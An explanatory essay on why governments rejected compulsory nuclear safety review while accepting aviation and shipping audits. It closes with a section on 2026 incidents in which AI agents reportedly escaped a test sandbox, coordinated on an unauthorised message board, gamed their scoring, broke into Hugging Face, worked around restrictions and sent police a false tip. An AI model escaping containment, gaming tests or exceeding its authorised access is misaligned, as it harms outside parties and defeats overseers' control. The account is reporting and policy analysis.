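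ICAO says its audits have become steadily more open. In the voluntary phase, only the audited state saw its results. From 1999 all member states could read a summary, and after the 2004 reforms they could read the full report. In March 2006 the heads of the national aviation authorities agreed to publish results on the internet.

But each state could choose how much to show the public. *Going Public Again*, an article in AeroSafety World (2008), found that by July 2008 only 14 states had posted a full report from the current round, while another 14 had posted just a one-page chart. A further 47 had agreed to post only the chart, including Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands, which had all agreed to publish a full summary report in the first round.

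Officials in other governments could read ICAO's full reports on a secure website, and could restrict an airline. In 2007 ICAO also created a separate warning, the "significant safety concern", for states with serious gaps in their oversight of airlines or other operators. If a state does not resolve the concern quickly, ICAO tells all its members and, under a later rule, the public.

Thailand received such a warning after an audit in early 2015 found that its authority had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO made the warning public in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and began to re-examine its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. ICAO imposed no penalty, but its finding gave other governments grounds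 to act.

### Audit scores and accidents

ICAO turns each audit into a percentage showing how much of an effective oversight system the state has in place. It is hard to tell whether a higher score means fewer crashes, because fatal accidents are so rare that a small country with a weak aviation authority may go years without one. Rich countries also tend to have better-staffed authorities and newer aircraft, so even a clear correlation between scores and accident rates would not prove that audits save lives.

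Indonesia's audit shows that a score may match other judgements of risk only loosely. ICAO's auditors visited in February 2007 and found that the country lacked 45% of what they checked for, slightly worse than the average of 40% for the 66 states audited by then. But an Indonesian airliner had crashed on New Year's Day with 102 people aboard, and another crashed in March, killing 21. The FAA downgraded Indonesia in April, and the European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in July. The EU, which had begun publishing a list of banned airlines in 2006, evidently took more than ICAO's score into account.

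Some audit findings also have little to do with danger. *AeroSafety World* noted that Canada, New Zealand and Sudan all lacked a proper procedure for identifying where their rules differed from ICAO's. Their safety records were very different. The audits measure whether a government can notice and correct unsafe practices, but a good score does not show that it always does.

### The shipping audits

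Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country where its owner registered it, and that country must make sure the ship meets international rules. Owners can choose among many flags, so a country that inspects strictly may lose business to one that doesn't.

In 1999 the United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for binding measures to make ships of all flags comply. IMO's *Historic background* traces its audits to this request. Two oil spills then added to the pressure. The Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999, and the Bahamian-flagged *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002.

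IMO's history records one objection to the proposals, though it names no country that opposed audits outright. When a group of countries proposed in April 2002 to strengthen the guidelines for flag states, others replied that the rules should cover every member's responsibilities. IMO therefore wrote a code that also applies to port and coastal states. The broader scope probably made the scheme easier for countries with large ship registers to accept, because it no longer singled them out.

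The IMO Assembly approved a voluntary audit scheme in principle in November 2003 and adopted its rules two years later. Between September 2006 and December 2015, IMO audited 67 member states, about two fifths of its membership. The IAEA's voluntary plant reviews had reached a larger share of nuclear countries over a similar period. IMO's members had already decided in 2009 to make the audits compulsory in stages.

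Unlike ICAO, IMO put the duty into treaties, by amending the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and conventions on pollution, crew training and the loading of ships. Audits became mandatory on 1 January 2016, when most of the amendments took effect, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. Governments could do this fairly quickly because SOLAS has an unusual procedure for technical changes. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless it is opposed by more than a third of the parties, or by parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An amendment to the CNS, by contrast, fails if too many parties do nothing.

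The auditors check whether a state has turned the treaties into national law, supervises the private companies that survey ships on its behalf, and investigates accidents. They normally return within seven years. IMO records the audits in an online database, announced in *A new module containing information on audits*, but the public can read a state's full report only if that state agrees. IMO cannot fine a government that does badly in an audit or refuses one.

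### Inspections in port

The stronger pressure on shipping comes from port inspections. Under SOLAS, port officials may board a foreign ship, check its certificates and condition, and detain it if it is unsafe to sail. A country can't exempt its ships from these inspections by staying out of the treaty, because ports must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably.

Port authorities also share what they find. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany in 1978, Western European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Canada and others joined later. Members rank flags on white, grey and black lists according to how often ships flying them are detained, and can ban a ship with a bad record from every port in the region.

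Since 2011 these rules have given flag states a commercial reason to accept an IMO audit, which was then still voluntary. A ship counts as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has been audited. Inspectors examine low-risk ships every two to three years, standard ones about once a year and high-risk ones about every six months. Each inspection can delay a ship, and a detention can cost its owner far more, so a registry that refused an audit had less to offer shipowners.

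This pressure works only if a ship needs to use ports with strict inspections. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers outside Europe, often under the flags of countries with little capacity to supervise them, and some under false flags. Their owners have largely avoided the ports most likely to detain the ships.

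## Why the accidents did not lead to compulsory review

Governments rejected binding nuclear safety standards or compulsory reviews in 1986, 1994, 2011 and 2015. In the same decades, many of them agreed to compulsory audits of their aviation and shipping authorities, and European Union members agreed to reviews of their nuclear regulators. A good explanation of the refusals has to be consistent with governments accepting these other schemes.

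### Sovereignty

Opponents of compulsory review most often gave sovereignty as their reason. If governments refused because they would not let outsiders judge their nuclear safety, they would have refused in every period and objected less to proposals that gave outsiders less power. The refusals of 1986, 1994 and 2011 fit this explanation well. Pelzer told the 2011 conference that any treaty obligation restricts sovereignty and that states are especially reluctant to accept one in the nuclear field. As Washington points out, even the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States".

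Sovereignty explains less well why states put up determined resistance to the Swiss amendment, which gave outsiders no right to enter a plant. It also does not explain why the United States, China and India accept audits of their aviation and shipping authorities, or why most states admit safeguards inspectors. Washington explains that governments recognised early that a country diverting nuclear material to weapons threatened everyone else's security, but considered reactor safety a domestic matter. So governments will give up some sovereignty if they get enough in return.

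Sovereignty also cannot explain why countries changed their positions, since every state was sovereign throughout. France opposed an international inspectorate in 1986 and called for mandatory inspections in 2011. West Germany and Finland moved the other way between 1986 and 1993.

Russia's reversal is the hardest to explain. In 2011 it proposed adding duties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), though its formal amendments were milder than what it had first suggested. Three years later it worked with the United States to stop a Swiss text that set only a general objective.

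Possible reasons include the greater pressure the Swiss text put on Russia's Chernobyl-type reactors and Russia's stated wish to avoid a split between the parties. The evidence is a few speeches and the accounts of anonymous diplomats, which is not enough to show which reason mattered most.

### The cost of old plants

If cost had decided the matter, countries with old reactors would have opposed strict standards, countries with new ones would have objected less, and advisory reviews would have met little resistance. The dispute over the Swiss amendment roughly fit this pattern. The United States and Russia had many old reactors and opposed the amendment, while diplomats said that China and India, whose plants were mostly new or still to be built, gave it some support.

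Cost also mattered in the negotiations that ended in 1994. In 1990 the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after Chernobyl, suggested that Western standards would require the older Soviet-designed reactors to shut immediately. GAO reports that four of these reactors in the former East Germany closed after unification because they could not meet West German standards. Countries short of electricity had less choice. Armenia closed its Soviet-designed plant in 1989 after an earthquake, but later reopened it despite safety concerns.

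The cost of upgrading reactors does not explain the positions governments took in 1986. The Soviet government had 50 reactors, including those of the Chernobyl type, yet it proposed an agreement to follow the IAEA's technical recommendations. The United States refused binding standards, although its plants would probably have needed fewer changes to meet them. The reviewers that IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed in 2011 could not have ordered anyone to spend money, though a critical report might have created pressure to do so.

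France's support for the Swiss amendment suggests that a government's position depended less on the age of its plants than on how much the rule required beyond what the government already planned to do. France had many old reactors but was already paying for expensive upgrades, so the amendment would have added little to its costs. It might have added a great deal to costs in the United States.

### Depth and membership

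Political scientists call this distance the depth of a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define it as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to researchers who had found that states usually comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, and states may comply with treaties because they choose treaties that require little of them.

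Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each is tempted to cheat by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A threat to bring back high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to bring them back permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much each country values future gains.

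In the model, a country can punish another for cheating by cheating in return. This works for tariffs but not for reactor safety. Austria, for example, could not have punished the Soviet Union for running a dangerous reactor by building one of its own.

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract broad participation, get its members to comply, and make them change their behaviour substantially, all at the same time. Achieving one or two of these is easy. Nearly every country belongs to the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all the members comply, but it does not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts, but Canada, which had joined it, had emissions 30% above its target in 2005.

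The CNS, with its wide membership and general duties, is closer to the framework convention. This fits Barrett's 1994 prediction, described in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow.

Barrett (2018) argues that countries often do better with a modest treaty that all of them join than with a strict one that only some join. American officials had made much the same argument for the CNS, and Switzerland accepted a similar one when it withdrew its amendment in 2015.

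### Replies to the trade-off

The choice between depth and membership may be less stark than this. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that it arises when all members have to adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit. The limit will match the wishes of the sixth most willing country, because a majority would vote down anything stricter or looser. If only the five most willing countries form the treaty, the limit will match the third's wishes. But if each country can have its own limit, a reluctant one can join without weakening anyone else's limit.

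Many environmental treaties vary their members' duties. *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making* (Farias and Roger, 2023) examines the special treatment that such treaties give to developing countries. Nuclear negotiators had similar options. They could have given old reactors a longer timetable, as GAO suggested in 1991. Switzerland's 2011 protocol would have bound only the states that joined it, and Switzerland's later amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it.

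Opponents could therefore have kept every nuclear country in the Convention on Nuclear Safety while letting some accept stricter duties, though the treaty would then have had two levels of obligation.

It is also uncertain how general the trade-off is. Downs and colleagues ask whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a broad community, and answer, "We do not know." Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. If nuclear treaties are similar, the fear of losing members was a better argument against a binding standard than against compulsory review.

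Voting rules also mattered, since the EU and the shipping treaties had easier procedures than the CNS. But governments were writing new treaties in 1986, so no amendment rule constrained them, and Amano's 2011 plan did not require a treaty change. ICAO also introduced its audits without amending its treaty. Procedure can delay a rule for years, but governments that want the rule can often find another way to adopt it.

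### Disasters as openings for change

Between June and September 2011, states turned a plan for random reviews into an invitation to host them voluntarily. One diplomat said thoughts of Fukushima were fading. If fading memory was the main reason the plan was weakened, proposals should have done best soon after an accident.

The other cases do not follow this pattern. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments declined to adopt binding standards or inspections even though they were still dealing with contaminated food. The Swiss amendment won its vote three years after Fukushima. The EU made reviews of nuclear regulators compulsory in 2009, when there had been no recent reactor accident.

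Even in 2011, the timing suggests a cause besides fading public attention. The IAEA made the missions explicitly voluntary only 18 days after it sent out the first draft of its Action Plan, and public interest is unlikely to have collapsed that quickly. Governments that had always disliked compulsory review probably objected once they had a draft in front of them, and fading attention may have made it easier for them to do so.

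Research on disasters helps explain why only some accidents change policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 caused highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in the US Congress over oil spill legislation. The effects of the Three Mile Island accident were harder to see, and it led to less concrete results. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises the wider finding that problems tend to get more attention when there is greater damage and more news coverage, but that what happens next depends heavily on the politics of the field.

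Nobody had a detailed treaty text for compulsory nuclear review ready in 1986, and Amano presented his plan more than three months after the tsunami. By contrast, Congress had been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years when the tanker ran aground, and the drafters of the 1986 convention on reporting accidents could build on guidelines from the year before.

Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), proposes that governments learn from experience accumulated over several events. Aviation and shipping had frequent accidents to learn from, whereas nuclear power had two very large radioactive releases in 25 years, from different reactor types under different political systems. This may have made it harder for governments to agree on a common lesson, but two accidents are too few to test the idea.

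Disasters may also be more likely to change policy when critics of the existing policy mobilise intensely. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* suggests this as a hypothesis for further research, based on a comparison of 12 established democracies in the two years after the accident. But critics of nuclear power had little reason to campaign for IAEA reviews, since a good review could make a plant more acceptable to the public. They had much more to gain from national decisions to close plants or cancel new ones. The Netherlands dropped plans for two reactors after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close all of its plants after Fukushima.

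### Blame

Western governments could easily treat Chernobyl as a Soviet problem. Washington notes that the reactor's design defects were so serious that no Western country would have licensed it. After Fukushima, governments could blame Japan's weak regulator. If they rejected common rules because they blamed one country, we would expect them to have also seen little need for changes at home.

Western governments slowed or stopped building reactors after Chernobyl, and countries reassessed their own plants after Fukushima. Governments were willing to learn from Japan's accident, but they would not accept a legal obligation to one another to act on what they learned.

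Blame can also increase support for rules. Western alarm about Soviet-designed reactors revived the idea of a safety treaty in 1991. In aviation and shipping, objections to one-sided schemes helped produce audits that covered everyone.

Blame for the accidents explains the content of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) better than it explains why countries refused compulsory review. American officials saw the treaty largely as a way to put pressure on countries with weak safety programmes. They were less interested in a standard that reviewers could also apply to American plants.

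### Leverage

A country without reactors can suffer from a nuclear accident abroad but cannot cause one. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, explain how such one-sided harm affects the agreements states make. When states harm one another in similar ways, they tend to make narrow agreements in which each limits the harm it causes as long as the others do. When the harm flows mainly in one direction, as from an upstream country to a downstream one, the victim cannot offer or threaten the same thing in return, so states tend to link the problem to another issue.

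The countries that Chernobyl harmed had little leverage over the Soviet Union. GAO found that West Germany paid its farmers more than $100 million in compensation, Austria nearly $70 million, and Hungary and Britain about $10 million each. The Soviet Union refused to compensate the Western governments, and they had no simple way to make it pay.

In aviation and shipping, governments had leverage because they could withhold access to their airports and seaports. Leverage has also worked in the nuclear field where it existed. The European Union had it over countries that wanted to join, and some suppliers of nuclear technology required their customers to accept safeguards.

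The same rule-makers regulated oil tankers first without leverage and then with it. From 1954 to 1978, according to Downs and colleagues, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, so that tankers would not have to carry ballast water in oily cargo tanks. A ship without the right certificate could be barred from ports or detained, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners installed the tanks even though they were expensive and took up cargo space, and compliance became almost perfect.

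However, the new tanker rules both introduced a stronger penalty and replaced a rule about conduct far out at sea with one about equipment that an inspector could see in port. Some of the improvement must have come from easier checking. A duty to admit reviewers would also have been easy to check, because everyone can tell when a state refuses.

The lack of leverage over countries that rejected safety reviews was partly a choice, because exporters could have refused to sell them reactors, parts or fuel. US Senator Bob Graham proposed something similar in 1994. France exported reactors and supported compulsory review in 2011, but it did not make review a condition of its sales. An exporter that did so alone might have lost business to a competitor. Exporters acting together would have had more influence over countries new to nuclear power, but little over the United States, Russia or any other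 country that could build its own plants.

The EU directive fits this explanation only partly. No injured country forced it on the others, and EU members already shared a court and majority voting.

### Doubts about compulsion

Some opponents may have sincerely believed that compulsory rules would not make plants safer, and they had reasonable grounds for doubt. Washington writes that it is hard to prove that one way of regulating reactors is safer than another, and that operators can often make up for a design weakness by changing their procedures. A plant that is safe enough might therefore fail a uniform standard. Pelzer adds that a regulator's independence is mainly an attitude of its staff, which a legal definition cannot guarantee. France argued in 1986 that international responsibility would make national authorities less careful.

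These arguments are stronger against detailed standards than against advisory reviews, in which experts can assess each plant individually. The American nuclear industry had accepted such reviews at home. After Three Mile Island it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and evaluates plants. By 1991 all 54 American nuclear utilities belonged to it. The United States evidently thought outside experts could help an operator, but this did not mean that an international agency should have the power to send them.

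Doubt about whether compulsory review improves safety does not seem to have stopped others from supporting it. ICAO's members accepted compulsory audits before anyone could show that higher audit scores meant fewer crashes. France supported mandatory nuclear inspections in 2011, although a more binding system had not yet been shown to produce better results.

Washington notes that when review is voluntary, publicity may push plants with poor reviews to improve, but may also persuade them to stop inviting reviewers. Compulsory review would prevent plants from avoiding bad publicity this way, but it would not guarantee a frank review, because a plant could still hide information from the team.

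### The explanations compared

In the table, "yes" means that an explanation fits what governments did and the reasons they gave. The last column shows whether the explanation can also account for the compulsory reviews that governments did accept. The ratings are judgements, and the four nuclear cases are not independent, because many states took part in all of them.

| Explanation | 1986 | 1994 | 2011 | 2015 | EU, aviation and shipping |
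|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cost of old plants | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure and membership | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Fading attention | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Blame on one country | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Lack of leverage | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only partly for the EU |
| Doubts about compulsion | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

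The explanation that fits the most cases is that supporters of binding rules lacked leverage, and it works best when combined with how much the proposals required of states. Countries such as the United States and Russia would have had to give up the most, mainly by ceding sovereignty and paying for upgrades, and supporters had nothing to offer or withhold that would have made up for it.

This conclusion rests on only three successful schemes. Their audits cost little, they dealt mainly with public authorities, and their procedures were easier than those of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), so it is hard to separate the effect of leverage from these other factors. The evidence against a pure sovereignty explanation is stronger, because it includes several countries that changed sides and reviews that the same states accepted in other fields. Any account of Russia's motives is still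 a guess.

### Whether the outcome was a failure

Some people would say there is no failure to explain, because governments achieved much of the purpose of compulsory review without it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* reported a general increase in safety requirements worldwide after the accident. Operators in France, the United States and elsewhere added emergency equipment. The World Association of Nuclear Operators gave companies a way to learn from one another without a treaty, and by 1991 it represented 144 operators in 29 countries.

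By September 1991, the IAEA's voluntary OSART missions had reviewed about 15% of the world's reactors and about 21% of the Soviet-designed ones. As a group, the countries with the most worrying designs were not keeping reviewers out, but they could still choose which of their reactors the reviewers saw.

Even where requirements became stricter, the weakest plants may not have met them, and hosts of review visits may not have followed the advice they received. Washington reports a suggestion that governments ignored many recommendations, possibly because they wanted confirmation that their plants were safe more than they wanted advice.

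Severe accidents are too rare for anyone to tell by counting them whether compulsory review reduces the risk. Suppose each of 440 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year. On average, there would be about 2.2 such accidents in fifty years, or 1.1 if compulsory review halved the risk. Even if review did not reduce the risk at all, there would be a 35% chance of at most one accident in that time.

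Records of safety improvements would be more useful. Researchers could compare how soon similar plants inside and outside the European Union made particular improvements, such as filtered vents or better flood protection. They would have to allow for differences in wealth and in each country's existing plans. If the plants outside the EU improved just as quickly, the lack of a worldwide duty probably did little harm. If improvements came late mainly at plants that had avoided review or ignored its advice, the case for compulsion would be much stronger.

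The IAEA could also test whether it matters who chooses the plants to be reviewed. Willing countries could let the agency pick some of their plants at random and choose others themselves, and the same kind of team would visit both groups. If serious problems were no more common at the randomly chosen plants, letting governments choose would look fairly harmless. If they were much more common, that would suggest the voluntary system had been missing the plants that most needed a visit.

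## International responses to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers without being told to. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. In October, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites. These incidents are a first test of whether governments will accept binding international rules for AI after something goes wrong, but a weak one because the incidents did little harm.

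### Who was harmed

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two outside groups, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and Redwood Research (which studies AI safety). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working alone communicated on an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

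About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other models or datasets that its customers use. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

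Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had several smaller incidents. In one group of tests, a configuration error gave its models access to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four runs and that another attacked outside systems. Anthropic told everyone affected.

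On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, compared with the two days the Soviet government took to tell the IAEA about Chernobyl. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

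These accounts include no deaths, injuries or evacuations, whereas Chernobyl caused all three and contaminated food across Europe. Few foreign governments had damage of their own to complain about after the AI incidents, because the best-known victims, like both developers, were in the United States. The incidents were more like near misses, but they showed that agents could escape a test and attack real systems, which could as easily have been in another country.

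### The responses by type

The table sorts the main responses by the four kinds of obligation that "binding" can refer to.

| Response | Duty to notify | Binding standard | Compulsory review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland's call, 21 September | Asks for shared reporting of serious incidents | Asks for common standards | Asks companies for mandatory testing and outside evaluation | None |
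| Evaluators admitted by Anthropic and OpenAI, October and November | None | None | Review by agreement with the company | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Recognises the value of sharing information | Refers to national standards | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | None | A court could order changes at one company | State investigators can demand information | $2,500 per violation, and any profits from it |
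| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Asks for openness about incidents and near misses | Asks for a common framework | Asks for independent oversight | None |

Only the lawsuit can force anyone to do anything, and it rests on the law of a single American state.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. He alleges that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. His office began investigating after the break-in, which it calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on two old, general bodies of law, those against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

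Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

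The complaint's most informative allegation, as reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27. The two figures may be based on different definitions of losing control, and no court has tested them yet. They still suggest that an authority with legal powers learns more than a company chooses to publish. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety had no such powers over Japan, and they never saw TEPCO's tsunami calculation.

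OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also attacked outside systems. But if other companies have the same problem, that is a reason for a general rule, and suing one company is a slow way to get one.

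A victory for California would not give other governments a right to information about the next incident. It could still indirectly protect people abroad, because a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would apply to models used worldwide.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France met with about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signers has kept growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the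 United Kingdom but dropped the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica (2026).

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

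The text's wording on outside review supports that criticism. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The nuclear parties' 2012 objectives on hosting reviews contained the same phrase, and in both cases those under review decide when a review is appropriate.

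In a firmer passage, the signers "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. But each country's own authorities set or recognise these standards, so a country without standards has nothing to enforce. The declaration sets no common limit on model capabilities and no deadlines.

On incidents, the signers of the Paris text "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. This is much weaker than the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which at least obliges a state to report "forthwith" once it accepts that an accident could matter to its neighbours. But the Paris text covers more kinds of event, since it mentions warning signs of serious harm as well as harm itself.

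Two other promises respond more directly to what happened in July. Developers commit to having ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", a question Chernobyl had also raised.

Official versions of the declaration differ on whether to list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include it, but the Canadian version does not. The difference has no legal effect because the declaration is non-binding, but verification is the part of any agreement that would require outside checks.

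Macron later suggested making market access depend on accepting the Call's principles, a condition the declaration does not contain. Such a condition would create the kind of pressure that made aviation and shipping audits work, because American and Chinese developers want foreign customers.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks of AI. He spoke at the end of a summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to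 manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That fairly describes what national regulators did in those fields, but it fits international nuclear rules less well, because no international body can hold the operator of a power plant to account.

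Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the proposal more modestly, as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him and adds that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses. Governments could therefore meet the one-year deadline without imposing any new duties. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them to the deadline.

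The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly an appeal for investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries. That investment is relevant to AI incidents because a warning about one is useful only to a government that can act on it. According to a World Bank report that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to demanding a penalty. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the power to cut off models to be "a condition of the sale". Small countries have some leverage over AI companies that Austria lacked against the Soviet Union, because they are customers. But Barbados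 is such a small market that its refusal to buy would matter to a large developer only if many other countries also refused.

### The American and Chinese positions

Norway and Finland had made the most ambitious request two months earlier. Their statement, published as the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models become dangerously capable.

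Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed the call by 21 September, and 32 states and the Commission supported it by 20 November. The first group included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. The supporters of AI rules are therefore in much the same position as the sponsors of binding nuclear rules in 1986, who had few of the world's reactors.

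The American government prefers to leave safety to the companies. In September President Donald Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement "focused mainly on self-regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) describes the disagreement between the two men that month. The administration still sent Bessent to the Paris discussion, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. American officials also attended every nuclear safety negotiation, where they helped remove the duties they disliked.

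There is less evidence on China. Chinese experts were due to attend the Bridgetown summit, but the government has not endorsed the Paris Call, and the September list of endorsements for the Nordic call does not include it. China has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. It may therefore object less to international AI bodies in general than to joining ones that other governments designed.

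Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That may be the next occasion for the United States and China, both G20 members, to take a position. But G20 decisions need every member's agreement and are political commitments without legal force.

### Evaluators under contract

Outside experts gained access to the companies much faster than governments reached any agreement. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the July break-in. OpenAI extended their visit twice, from two days to six in total. They looked mostly at a single week, and they could not test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints the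 opening of their report, including a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text.

The two companies then made longer-lasting arrangements. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on topics agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

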